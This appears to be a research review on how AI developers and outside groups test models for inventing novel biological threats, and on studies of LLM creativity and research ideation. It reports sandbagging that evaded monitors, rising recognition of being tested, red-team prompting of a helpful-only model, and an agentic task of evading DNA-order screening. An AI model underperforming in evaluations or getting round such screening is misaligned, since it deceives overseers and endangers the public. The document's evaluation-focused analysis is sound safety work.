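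The larger uncertainty is whether a model that can invent ways to analyse protein data can also invent biological threats. Inventing an analysis method takes statistics and programming, and a model can try a hundred variations in an afternoon and see which works. An idea for a new biological threat concerns organisms, and feedback on it is slow or absent. A model could easily be much better at the first task than the second. If so, EUREKA-Bench scores might overstate the danger, or they might give a useful early warning because ability appears first where feedback is quick.

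### Choosing which ideas to test

A second new test, Bio-Probe, measures a skill related to invention. According to the description Turner quotes, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

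Bio-Probe supplies the hypotheses, so a model can do well without ideas of its own. But good selection can make up for mediocre ideas. If a laboratory has 200 suggestions for improving a baker's yeast, and 10 of them would work, testing them in random order takes about 20 experiments for each success. A model that recognises 80% of the good suggestions and wrongly approves 20% of the bad ones would approve 8 good suggestions and 38 bad ones. Testing only those 46 would take 5.75 experiments for each success, less than a third as many.

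When a developer assesses risk, it is hard to separate a model's ability to generate ideas from the ability to pick out the good ones. A model that produces many ideas, most of them poor, looks unimpressive to an expert who reads ten of them. It could look much more capable if it, or another model, could sort through thousands.

Bio-Probe's small size limits what it can show. If a model were right about 15 of 21 results, or 71%, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could be close to a coin toss. The results also come from only seven people, so several results may share a topic or a style of experiment.

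### Whether the new tests affect any decision

OpenAI describes both EUREKA-Bench and Bio-Probe as internal and exploratory. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess Critical biological capabilities under a separate heading from "additional informational assessments", and exploratory tests probably belong with the latter. If so, an unusually high novelty score could lead the Safety Advisory Group to ask questions, but there would be no set score at which it had to.

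A third exploratory test fits this reading. Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out without help, using harmless organisms. The test is relevant to the other route to Critical, in which a model completes the whole engineering cycle by itself. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for this test.

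The prediction tests have become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, includes the same four tests. OpenAI also assessed GPT-Rosalind-6 on medicinal chemistry and genomics. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, as it had GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) sees small net progress on the Critical-level tests and doubts that the new models deserve the Critical label in biology, but is "not so confident that they don't".

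OpenAI names ideation as a bottleneck to Critical, but it currently decides whether a model is Critical mostly from tests of other abilities. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for leaving EUREKA-Bench out of these decisions. The test is new, nobody yet knows what score should cause alarm, and a threshold chosen in haste might be worse than none.

### Asking for dangerous ideas directly

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to prompt a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra for ideas about biological threats, both existing and new. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge who was looking for something dangerous to pursue. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group.

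In the passage Turner reproduces, the experts concluded that, overall, the model showed "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel scenarios, which in Boden's terms is a failure at combination.

This exercise provides the most direct public evidence on whether models can invent new methods, and the result is reassuring, within limits. Its main weakness is that it imitated a user without expertise, while a model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an *expert* to develop a new threat. An expert would ask sharper questions, reject poor answers and build on half-formed suggestions that a beginner would pass over. The two testers knew enough to act as experts, but their instructions were to keep the prompts minimal.

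Two experts is also a very small sample. Suppose that 40% of qualified experts could get a worrying new idea out of a model. Two experts chosen at random would both fail 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and would tell the developer that the model was weak. OpenAI calls the exercise a pilot. In the card for the earlier Astra, it cautions that its evaluations give a lower bound on ability, because better prompting or longer runs could reveal more.

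Mowshowitz raises the possibility that a model might hold back during testing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The company had already found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform on purpose, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Underperformance seems particularly hard to detect in open-ended ideation, because nobody knows how good the answers should be. On a question set, testers can notice when a new model does much worse than the previous one, but the ideation exercise was new and had no earlier result for comparison. Mowshowitz raises this as a general concern, though, and does not infer it from the biology scores.

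SecureBio ran its own tests before the release, which provide a partial check. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability and no "distinct step change". The model scored about 61% on a virology test, three points above GPT-6 Astra, while PhD-level experts score about 22%. It did worse than earlier models on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

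SecureBio used four approaches: knowledge benchmarks, agentic tasks, a test of refusals, and questioning by its own virologists. None has the stated aim of testing for new ideas. The nearest may be a task in which an agent tries to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because an unfamiliar approach could succeed there. The helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. In another task, agents rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance. A result above 100% means the copy beat the original, but the score doesn't show whether the model had an original idea or just tuned the tool better.

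### When weak ideas decide the outcome

Judgements about a model's ideas directly affect whether Anthropic decides it has crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, fell short of functionally replacing rare expert talent.

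The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision listed weak ideation, poor judgement and poor calibration among the main reasons for it. Weak ideation counts heavily because the threshold is about whether a model can replace a specialist on a weapons programme, who has to know the field, have ideas, choose between them and recognise the limits of their own advice. A model that clearly lacks any one of these abilities cannot replace the specialist, however good it is at the rest.

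Gaps in knowledge used to be the easiest weakness to find in a model, but they no longer are. SecureBio ranks Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, alongside GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its virology test, far above the experts. As models pass more knowledge tests, the argument that they remain below the threshold increasingly depends on weaknesses in their judgement and ideas, which are the hardest things to measure.

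Anthropic does consider whether its models have good ideas, and it treats a lack of them as evidence of safety. The worry is then that testers might miss a good idea because it is unfamiliar, mark the model down, and judge it safer than it is. This risk is smaller for Mythos 5.1 because the model also failed on judgement and calibration. If a future model gave sound, well-calibrated advice, the safety conclusion would depend only on how testers rated its ideas.

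The outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

The reviewers' first complaint is that the human-run evaluations rely on too few experts. Fewer than ten may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on help with chemical weapons. If each expert had the same invented 40% chance of success as before, all three would fail 22% of the time, while a group of ten would all fail less than 1% of the time. The reviewers also expect such evaluations to become impractical as models improve faster, because each takes time and relies on subjective grades. They had not seen Anthropic introduce a new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

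The reviewers also questioned the model's budget in that automated test, which involves designing RNA sequences. Human participants had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a research scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and they estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Two hours of a scientist's time would cost six to ten times as much as the tokens. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a tight budget could lead the test to understate their ability. The reviewers could not be certain that the model had underperformed, but they suggested that Anthropic raise the budget, show how the score changes as it rises, or explain why the current one is right.

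The number of attempts may matter even more when testing for inventiveness than for knowledge. A few attempts will usually show whether a model can recall a fact, but a good new idea may turn up only once in several hundred. If the chance is 1 in 500 each time, 20 attempts will find one about 4% of the time, and 1,000 attempts will find one about 86% of the time. An expert who reads 20 answers and an attacker who generates 1,000 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The attacker would still have to pick the good idea out from the other 999.

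The reviewers' strongest criticism was that nobody outside Anthropic appeared to have checked the biological and chemical conclusions before release. For other risks, such as a model acting autonomously, Anthropic gave outside groups a version close to the final one. The reviewers found no sign that it had done something similar for biological and chemical risks, even though the company had become less confident in this area. They proposed that an outside assessor see all the unpublished data behind the decision and publish a conclusion.

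SecureBio, an outside group, found a fault in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It received the model on 26 October, three weeks before the public release, and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the outer layer of filters turned off, an early version refused only 2% of requests in the DNA-screening task, where previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. Safeguards are easier to check than a model's ideas. An outside group given a few weeks could repeat Anthropic's expert interviews, but it would have the same difficulty judging the model's proposals.

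### The testing dilemma

Testing for novel threats is difficult partly because the test itself can be dangerous. Testers who ask a model for a new biological threat learn something at little risk if it fails. But if it succeeds, a dangerous idea now exists in a computer log and in the memory of everyone who read it, and the testers still don't know whether it would work.

OpenAI reduced the hazard in its ideation exercise by keeping the group small and withholding specific findings, on the grounds that publishing them might draw attention to harmful insights. This seems right, but outsiders cannot see which prompts the experts tried, or whether they dismissed something they should have taken seriously. Keeping the group small also makes it harder to fix the shortage of experts, since each additional expert may come away with a dangerous idea.

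The less a proxy evaluation resembles the dangerous task, the safer it is to run and the harder its result is to interpret. For the coronavirus test, OpenAI used results from experiments that academics had already completed with existing viral proteins and test viruses that could not reproduce. The evolution test concerns viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus task is less directly relevant to threats than the real design problem, and that the evolution task is not directly relevant.

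Checking whether a harmless proxy works requires running the dangerous test it is meant to replace. The natural method would be to give both tests to many models, including some that might pass the dangerous one, and see whether the scores rise together. If the correlation were 0.5, for instance, the harmless test would account for only a quarter of the variation in scores on the dangerous one (0.5² = 0.25).

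Developers could use harmless fields to test whether inventiveness carries over from one field to another. They might check whether models that score well for novelty on EUREKA-Bench also produce better new ideas about batteries or crop plants, which scientists can safely try out. If inventiveness carried over between several unrelated harmless fields, it would probably carry over to harmful ones. Otherwise, a low score on a harmless test would be poor evidence of safety. The comparison would take money and laboratory time, but it would not give anyone a dangerous idea.

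Cybersecurity mostly avoids the dilemma because testers can run a new attack on their own computer. OpenAI tested how Astra handled unfamiliar problems by giving it a set of software flaws that had become public only after its training data ended. During the test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI is reporting both to the software's maintainers, which should lead to fixes. The equivalent of a fix for a new biological threat would be a vaccine or treatment. That would take far longer to develop, and developers would have to start without proof that the threat was real.

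## How language models score on divergent thinking tests

Psychologists have tested people's inventiveness with harmless questions for more than sixty years. These tests seem to offer a way around the testing dilemma, since a model can list uses for a brick without endangering anyone. Most of the tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied answers to a question with no single right one. Language models now score about as well as the average person, and often better. They score below the most creative people, and their answers are unusually similar to one another.

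### The tests and how researchers score them

In the Alternative Uses Test, people think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. For a brick, building a house is a typical answer and a paperweight is a more creative one. Scorers count the ideas (fluency) and the categories they fall into (flexibility), and rate how detailed (elaboration) and uncommon (originality) the ideas are. Originality is the hardest to score because it usually takes human raters, who don't always agree. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026), four raters scored answers from 170 people and reached an agreement of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

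The Torrance tests are a broader set of exercises, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event or completing an unfinished drawing. Human raters score these too. The Torrance tests provide less evidence about language models than the other tests do, partly because researchers have tended to give models only one of the exercises.

A computer can score the Divergent Association Task by itself. People write ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, in all their meanings and uses. A program then looks up an embedding for each word, which is a long list of numbers calculated so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. It treats each embedding as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between every two arrows as their similarity. This is 1 for identical words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language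 Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, give the formula:

Score = 100 − 100 × (average similarity of all pairs)

Suppose someone writes *violin, glacier, tax, pepper, mosquito, justice, velvet, triangle, grandmother* and *anchor*. Ten words make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If the similarities between the words in each pair (invented here) add up to 8.55, their average is 0.19 and the score is 81. That is close to the average of 80.86 (standard deviation 6.58) for the 26,585 people in the dataset that Zhuo and colleagues used.

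If the person had written *iceberg* instead of *pepper*, and this had raised the similarity with *glacier* from 0.10 to 0.70 and changed nothing else, the total would be 9.15, the average 0.203 and the score 79.7. The original procedure counts only the first seven valid words, which leaves 21 pairs, so the same change would lower the score by 2.9 points instead of 1.3.

### Why the early comparisons disagreed

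GPT-4 scored well in its first tests of divergent thinking. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found that GPT-4 was more original than a group of 151 people on that task, the Alternative Uses Test and a test of imagined consequences.

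*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), by Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, lists eight published comparisons of people and language models. In two of them, both with small groups of psychology students, people were more original than the models. One of the two used GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

Studies may disagree partly because they let models give different numbers of answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to June 2026. Across four independent comparisons, models beat the average person by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. The largest gap came from Hubert and colleagues, who let GPT-4 answer at length and then cut its answers down to the number each person had given. Researchers who limited the model from the start found a moderate gap.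 Later ideas tend to be more original than earlier ones, in both models and people, so GPT-4 probably still benefited from having given more answers. Huang and colleagues warn that differences in the studies' tasks, scoring and participants may also have contributed.

### Newer and larger models

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models in early 2025 and found no sign of improvement since 2023. They gave each model the Divergent Association Task 100 times and compared the scores with those of 8,907 people. The models' average score was at the 60th percentile. GPT-4o reached only the 43rd, although another researcher had placed GPT-4 at the 83rd in 2023.

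That fall may reflect OpenAI's models more than the field, since Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3 and a test version of Grok all averaged around the 82nd percentile. The Alternative Uses Test results are also less clear than "no improvement" suggests. On five objects that two of the researchers had used to test GPT-4 in 2023, the average originality score rose from 3.22 to 3.67. This fairly large rise just missed statistical significance because there were so few scores to compare.

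Zhuo and colleagues compared models by size instead of date. They collected 700 answers from each of 35 models in ten families, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models scored higher on the Divergent Association Task, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The same pattern appeared when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films, though they might have reproduced some plots from their training data.

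If Zhuo and colleagues entered sizes in billions of parameters, their fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion and then declines slightly. The decline is weak evidence that the largest models score lower, because a curve of this kind has to turn somewhere and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are guesses. Over much of the range, differences between developers were at least as large as the effect of size. After adjusting for size, Mistral's models scored about 7 points higher than OpenAI's, which is more than one standard deviation of human scores.

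The study's most recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both are well behind the models that now worry safety testers, such as GPT-6 Astra. The trend suggests that greater size alone would not have given Astra an exceptional score, but developers also change how they train their models, and we cannot use the trend to predict the effect of those changes.

### The best people and the rarest answers

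A model that beats the average person on a divergent thinking test may still score well below inventive people. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, using 500 answers from each model. GPT-4 beat the average person, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched the average. No model, including those released up to June 2025, beat the average of the most creative half of people.

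If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half of people is at about the 79th percentile, so about one person in five scores above it. At its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of people. Chen and Ding had found that the same model scored higher than 96% of people, so its percentile depends a good deal on the settings and on the people in the comparison.

Domanti and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Alternative Uses Test. They divided 81 psychology students into more creative and less creative groups, and ChatGPT-4o scored between the two. Its scores clustered around the students' average, with few very low or very high.

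The highest scores matter most to a safety tester because an attacker needs only one good idea. Haase and colleagues seem to offer direct evidence of how often models reach such scores. Of 1,061 model scores on the Alternative Uses Test, only three, or 0.28%, reached the top tenth of human performance. They conclude that people are about 36 times as likely as models to produce a standout idea.

But each of those scores probably covers a whole list of ideas rather than a single one. Haase and colleagues asked for lists of up to 100 uses, yet they report only 56 or 112 scores for most models. One outstanding idea barely changes the average of a long list. If 99 uses are worth 3 points out of 5 and one is worth the full 5, the list averages 3.02. The result shows that models rarely produce outstanding lists, but it doesn't show how often they produce an outstanding idea.

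A model that rarely produces highly original ideas can also make up for this by generating more ideas. Suppose people's ideas average 50 points for originality with a standard deviation of 15, while a model's average 55 with a standard deviation of 8. About 2.3% of the human ideas would score above 80, but only 0.09% of the model's. A hundred people with one idea each would produce about two ideas above 80, while the model would produce about nine in 10,000 runs.

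This assumes that the runs are independent. If the nine best answers all restate the same idea, the attacker has only one idea.

### How alike the answers are

Individual models repeat words across lists. In the tests by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70%. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. The Divergent Association Task does not penalise this repetition because it scores only the distances between words within a list, so a model could give the same good list 500 times and score well each time. Raising GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduced the repetition and also raised its scores.

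Using several models helps less than one might expect. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and seven models from seven developers the Alternative Uses Test, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow. In Forward Flow, people start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind. Individually, the models were about as original as the people. Wenger and Kenett then measured the distance between the answers of each pair of models and each pair of people, where 0 means the same content.

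| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Similar phrasing might have made the models look more alike than they were. Wenger and Kenett checked this by comparing only one-word answers, which narrowed the gap on the Alternative Uses Test to an average distance of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised their average distance from 0.459 to 0.576. Five Llama models, all made by Meta, were barely more alike than models from different developers. A likely reason, given in the 2026 study *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, is that developers use much of the same web text and similar training methods.

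In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study of this similarity, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They also gave models a large set of open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

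Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant idea instead of two. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. Time was also one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tried.

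Schaeffer and colleagues' more important criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request against a baseline of answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of only 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8.

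Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. So the models did converge on the same ideas, but the effect was two to three times the baseline, far smaller than the original comparison had suggested. Nobody knows how people would compare on these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

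An attacker might try to overcome the repetition with better prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of how widely answers were spread. The share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers too mixed or vague to classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which a general instruction to be novel had only a marginal effect. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that, on practical problems, prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' solutions stayed alike and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

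The similarity of models' ideas probably lowers the risk somewhat. If most models suggest the same few ideas to everyone, defenders can ask the same models and prepare for the answers. This helps less with rare ideas, which an attacker could reach by chance or through persistent and clever prompting, and which a defender might never see. But if a common idea turned out to be both new and harmful, many people would get it at once.

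### What the scores actually measure

Familiarity with a test can raise a model's score. The Alternative Uses Test predates today's language models, and its questions, sample answers and scoring rules are widely available online, so Huang and colleagues treat the models' advantage on it as an upper limit. Haase and colleagues ran the Divergent Association Task with and without its name in the prompt. The instructions were otherwise almost identical, but naming the test moved Claude 3.5 from the 49th percentile to the 78th. The name may have led the model to draw on what it had learned about high-scoring answers, or simply to aim for a higher score.

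A deeper problem is that random words score very well. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program pick nouns at random from a dictionary database. Its lists scored at least as high as those of every model family they tested, at every temperature. They used a newer kind of embedding, but Chen and Ding had also found that random words generally scored higher with the standard one. A person who writes ten unrelated nouns has to resist the associations that come to mind, so the score measures something about the person. A random program has no associations to resist, and its list, like the cinder-block aeroplane, is original but useless.

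Nakajima and colleagues propose a version of the test that also requires relevance. The model gets a cue word, such as "unity", and writes ten nouns that are as different as possible but still connected with it. One model's list for "unity" included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". All the models gave words that were more relevant than random ones. Smaller models tended to give more varied words, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. The revised test addresses the original's worst flaw, but it doesn't measure whether an idea would work as a solution.

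For longer answers, researchers increasingly use language models as judges. Huang and colleagues describe LiveIdeaBench, a test in which more than 40 models propose research ideas, each from a single scientific keyword, across 1,180 keywords. A panel of language models then rates the ideas for originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities. This task is much closer to invention than listing nouns is, but the results are only as reliable as the judges' ratings.

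Domanti and colleagues report that an automated scorer trained for the Alternative Uses Test reached a correlation of 0.81 with human raters. General-purpose models agree less with human raters on less standard material. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people working on business problems and water conservation. Three trained people and six language models rated every idea. The models' average rating correlated with the human rating at 0.50, so one accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

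Some of the disagreement may not matter for safety. The models' ratings depended little on a product's brand or popularity, which influence human judges but have nothing to do with whether a weapon would work. Different models also applied different standards, which is more worrying because a developer could get a different answer about its new model's creativity by changing the judge. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard to check against.

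Even with perfect scoring, divergent thinking tests would be a weak guide to invention. In a 2015 meta-analysis that Haase and colleagues cite, divergent thinking had an average correlation of 0.27 with other measures of creativity, which was higher than for the other individual differences in the analysis. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the top tenth for divergent thinking would have about a 20% chance of being in the top tenth on the other measure, compared with 10% for a person chosen at random.

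The correlation is modest because inventors have to choose a problem, recognise which idea is promising, and refine and test it, as well as produce varied ideas. These abilities tend to go together to some extent in people, but it is not clear that they do in language models. Researchers have hardly tested whether a model's score on naming unrelated nouns predicts anything it invents. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models with better scores also wrote more varied stories, but they compared only three models and measured the stories' variety in a similar way to the noun test.

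### What a high or low score says about danger

A high score on one of these tests shows that a model can produce unusual combinations of words or ideas when asked, and on the Divergent Association Task a program that picks words at random can do that too. The tests don't measure whether the model knows enough biology or computer security to have a dangerous idea, or whether it could tell if the idea was any good, so a high score alone is not a reason for alarm.

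A low score offers little reassurance either. Most published scores are averages from one or two prompts, and naming the test changed one model's score by 29 percentile points. A determined attacker would try many more prompts. The model might also do poorly on questions about household objects but be inventive in a field where it has deep knowledge and can check its work.

The results on repetition are more useful to a safety tester than the scores. If a model keeps giving the same answer, asking it the same question 1,000 times may reveal little more than asking it ten times. Testers need to vary the wording, the role they give the model and the starting point, and count how many different ideas it produces. OpenAI's two pandemic experts used short, open-ended prompts when they asked GPT-6.2 Astra for new biological threats. Such prompts tend to bring out a model's most common ideas, so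 the weakness the experts observed may partly reflect their prompts.

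## Blinded studies of AI-generated research ideas

Asking a model for a research proposal tests invention more directly than asking it for uses of a brick. A good proposal draws on specialist knowledge and addresses a real problem. Experts can compare it with proposals from people, and someone can carry it out. In the first large study of this kind, reviewers who didn't know where each proposal came from judged a model's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas. That lead disappeared after other researchers carried out the ideas.

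### The first large comparison

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They paid each researcher $300 to write one idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. Every idea had to concern prompting, or how to instruct a language model, because such projects need little computing equipment. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving answers in mathematics. For each human idea, the comparison included a model's idea on the same topic.

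The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read summaries of related papers and produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic. A program removed near-duplicates, and the model expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament. The top 49 formed one group. For another group of 49, Si picked the best of the model's proposals by hand, and only 17 of these were also in the first group.

Writing style could have revealed whether a human or an AI wrote a proposal, so both followed the same template and a language model rewrote every proposal in one style. Si then checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

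Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the model's top-ranked ideas 5.64, and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. On feasibility, the human ideas scored 6.61 and the model's 6.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

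The novelty gap is real but modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would give a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The top scores are more interesting for a safety tester. The best-rated AI idea averaged 8.33 for novelty and the best human idea 7.00, whereas on the noun-listing test no model had beaten even the average of the more creative half of people. Each idea's average comes from only two to four reviews, though, so the top scores are partly due to luck.

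The human participants probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the participants ranked their submission at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The model's 49 proposals were selected from 28,000 raw ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment compares two whole procedures for generating and selecting ideas. That comparison is reasonable if the concern is an attacker who can also ask a model for thousands of ideas, but it doesn't show that the model is more inventive than a researcher who has had months to think.

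The reviewers also disagreed often. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66% for reviewers at a major AI conference. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but barely with those for feasibility (0.10).

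### How many of the ideas were distinct

Of the 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model generated more. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, later ran the same program with 500 raw ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones, only about 60 fewer than the 4,000 had produced.

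The exact figure depends on what counts as a duplicate. The program discarded an idea if the similarity between its embedding and that of any earlier idea was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found, with other material, that answers to the same request could exceed this threshold while expressing different ideas. The risk of a false match also grows with the length of the list. If a new idea had a 1% chance of matching each earlier one by accident, it would have only a 13% chance of surviving comparison with 200 of them (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). The filter may therefore account for some of the levelling off. But Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs of ideas by hand, and it seems unlikely that most of the 3,800 discarded ideas were different.

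An attacker using this method would soon run out of new suggestions, at least from one model and one style of prompt. But 200 ideas per topic is far more than the single idea each researcher wrote.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave ideas from the first experiment to 43 other researchers. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea from it, without knowing its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours building and testing the method, then wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the method itself. A new panel of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, scored the papers and code.

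| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the AI ideas' lead was illusory, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

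The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work and said that their enthusiasm depended on it. Those who read the finished paper could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or hadn't been compared with strong alternatives. Six of the model's ideas also included impractical studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the result.

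The drop in the AI ideas' novelty scores is the most revealing, because the methods had not changed. The second panel gave the human ideas almost the same novelty score as the first panel had, so it was not simply harsher about novelty. A likely explanation is that a confident description makes a method look more original than it is, while a full paper's comparisons to earlier work let reviewers see that the method is a small variation on something familiar.

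Chance may account for part of the fall in the other scores. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had started with an unusually high average rating for expected effectiveness, 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first experiment. The human ideas had started a little low. A fresh set of reviews would have narrowed the gap between the two groups even if nobody had carried out the ideas. This doesn't explain the fall in novelty, because the starting gap in novelty was close to that of the full set.

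In most cases, an idea's score as a proposal was a poor predictor of its score as a finished paper. Among the AI ideas, the more exciting proposals even tended to become the less exciting papers. This is a problem for companies that rely on experts' opinions of a model's ideas, as Anthropic partly does when it decides whether a model has crossed its threshold for novel weapons. The experts in this experiment overrated the AI ideas on average, which in a safety test would cause a false alarm. But the weak correlation means they must also have underrated some ideas, which are the ones a tester most needs to catch.

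### Old methods under new names

Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one because they don't know or remember the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi tested for this by asking 13 experts to assume that a document had borrowed its ideas and to look for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from the program that Si and colleagues had used, four proposals that they had published as examples, and ten papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist.

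The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents either matched an existing method step by step or took a large part of their method from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. With a sample this small, that percentage is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

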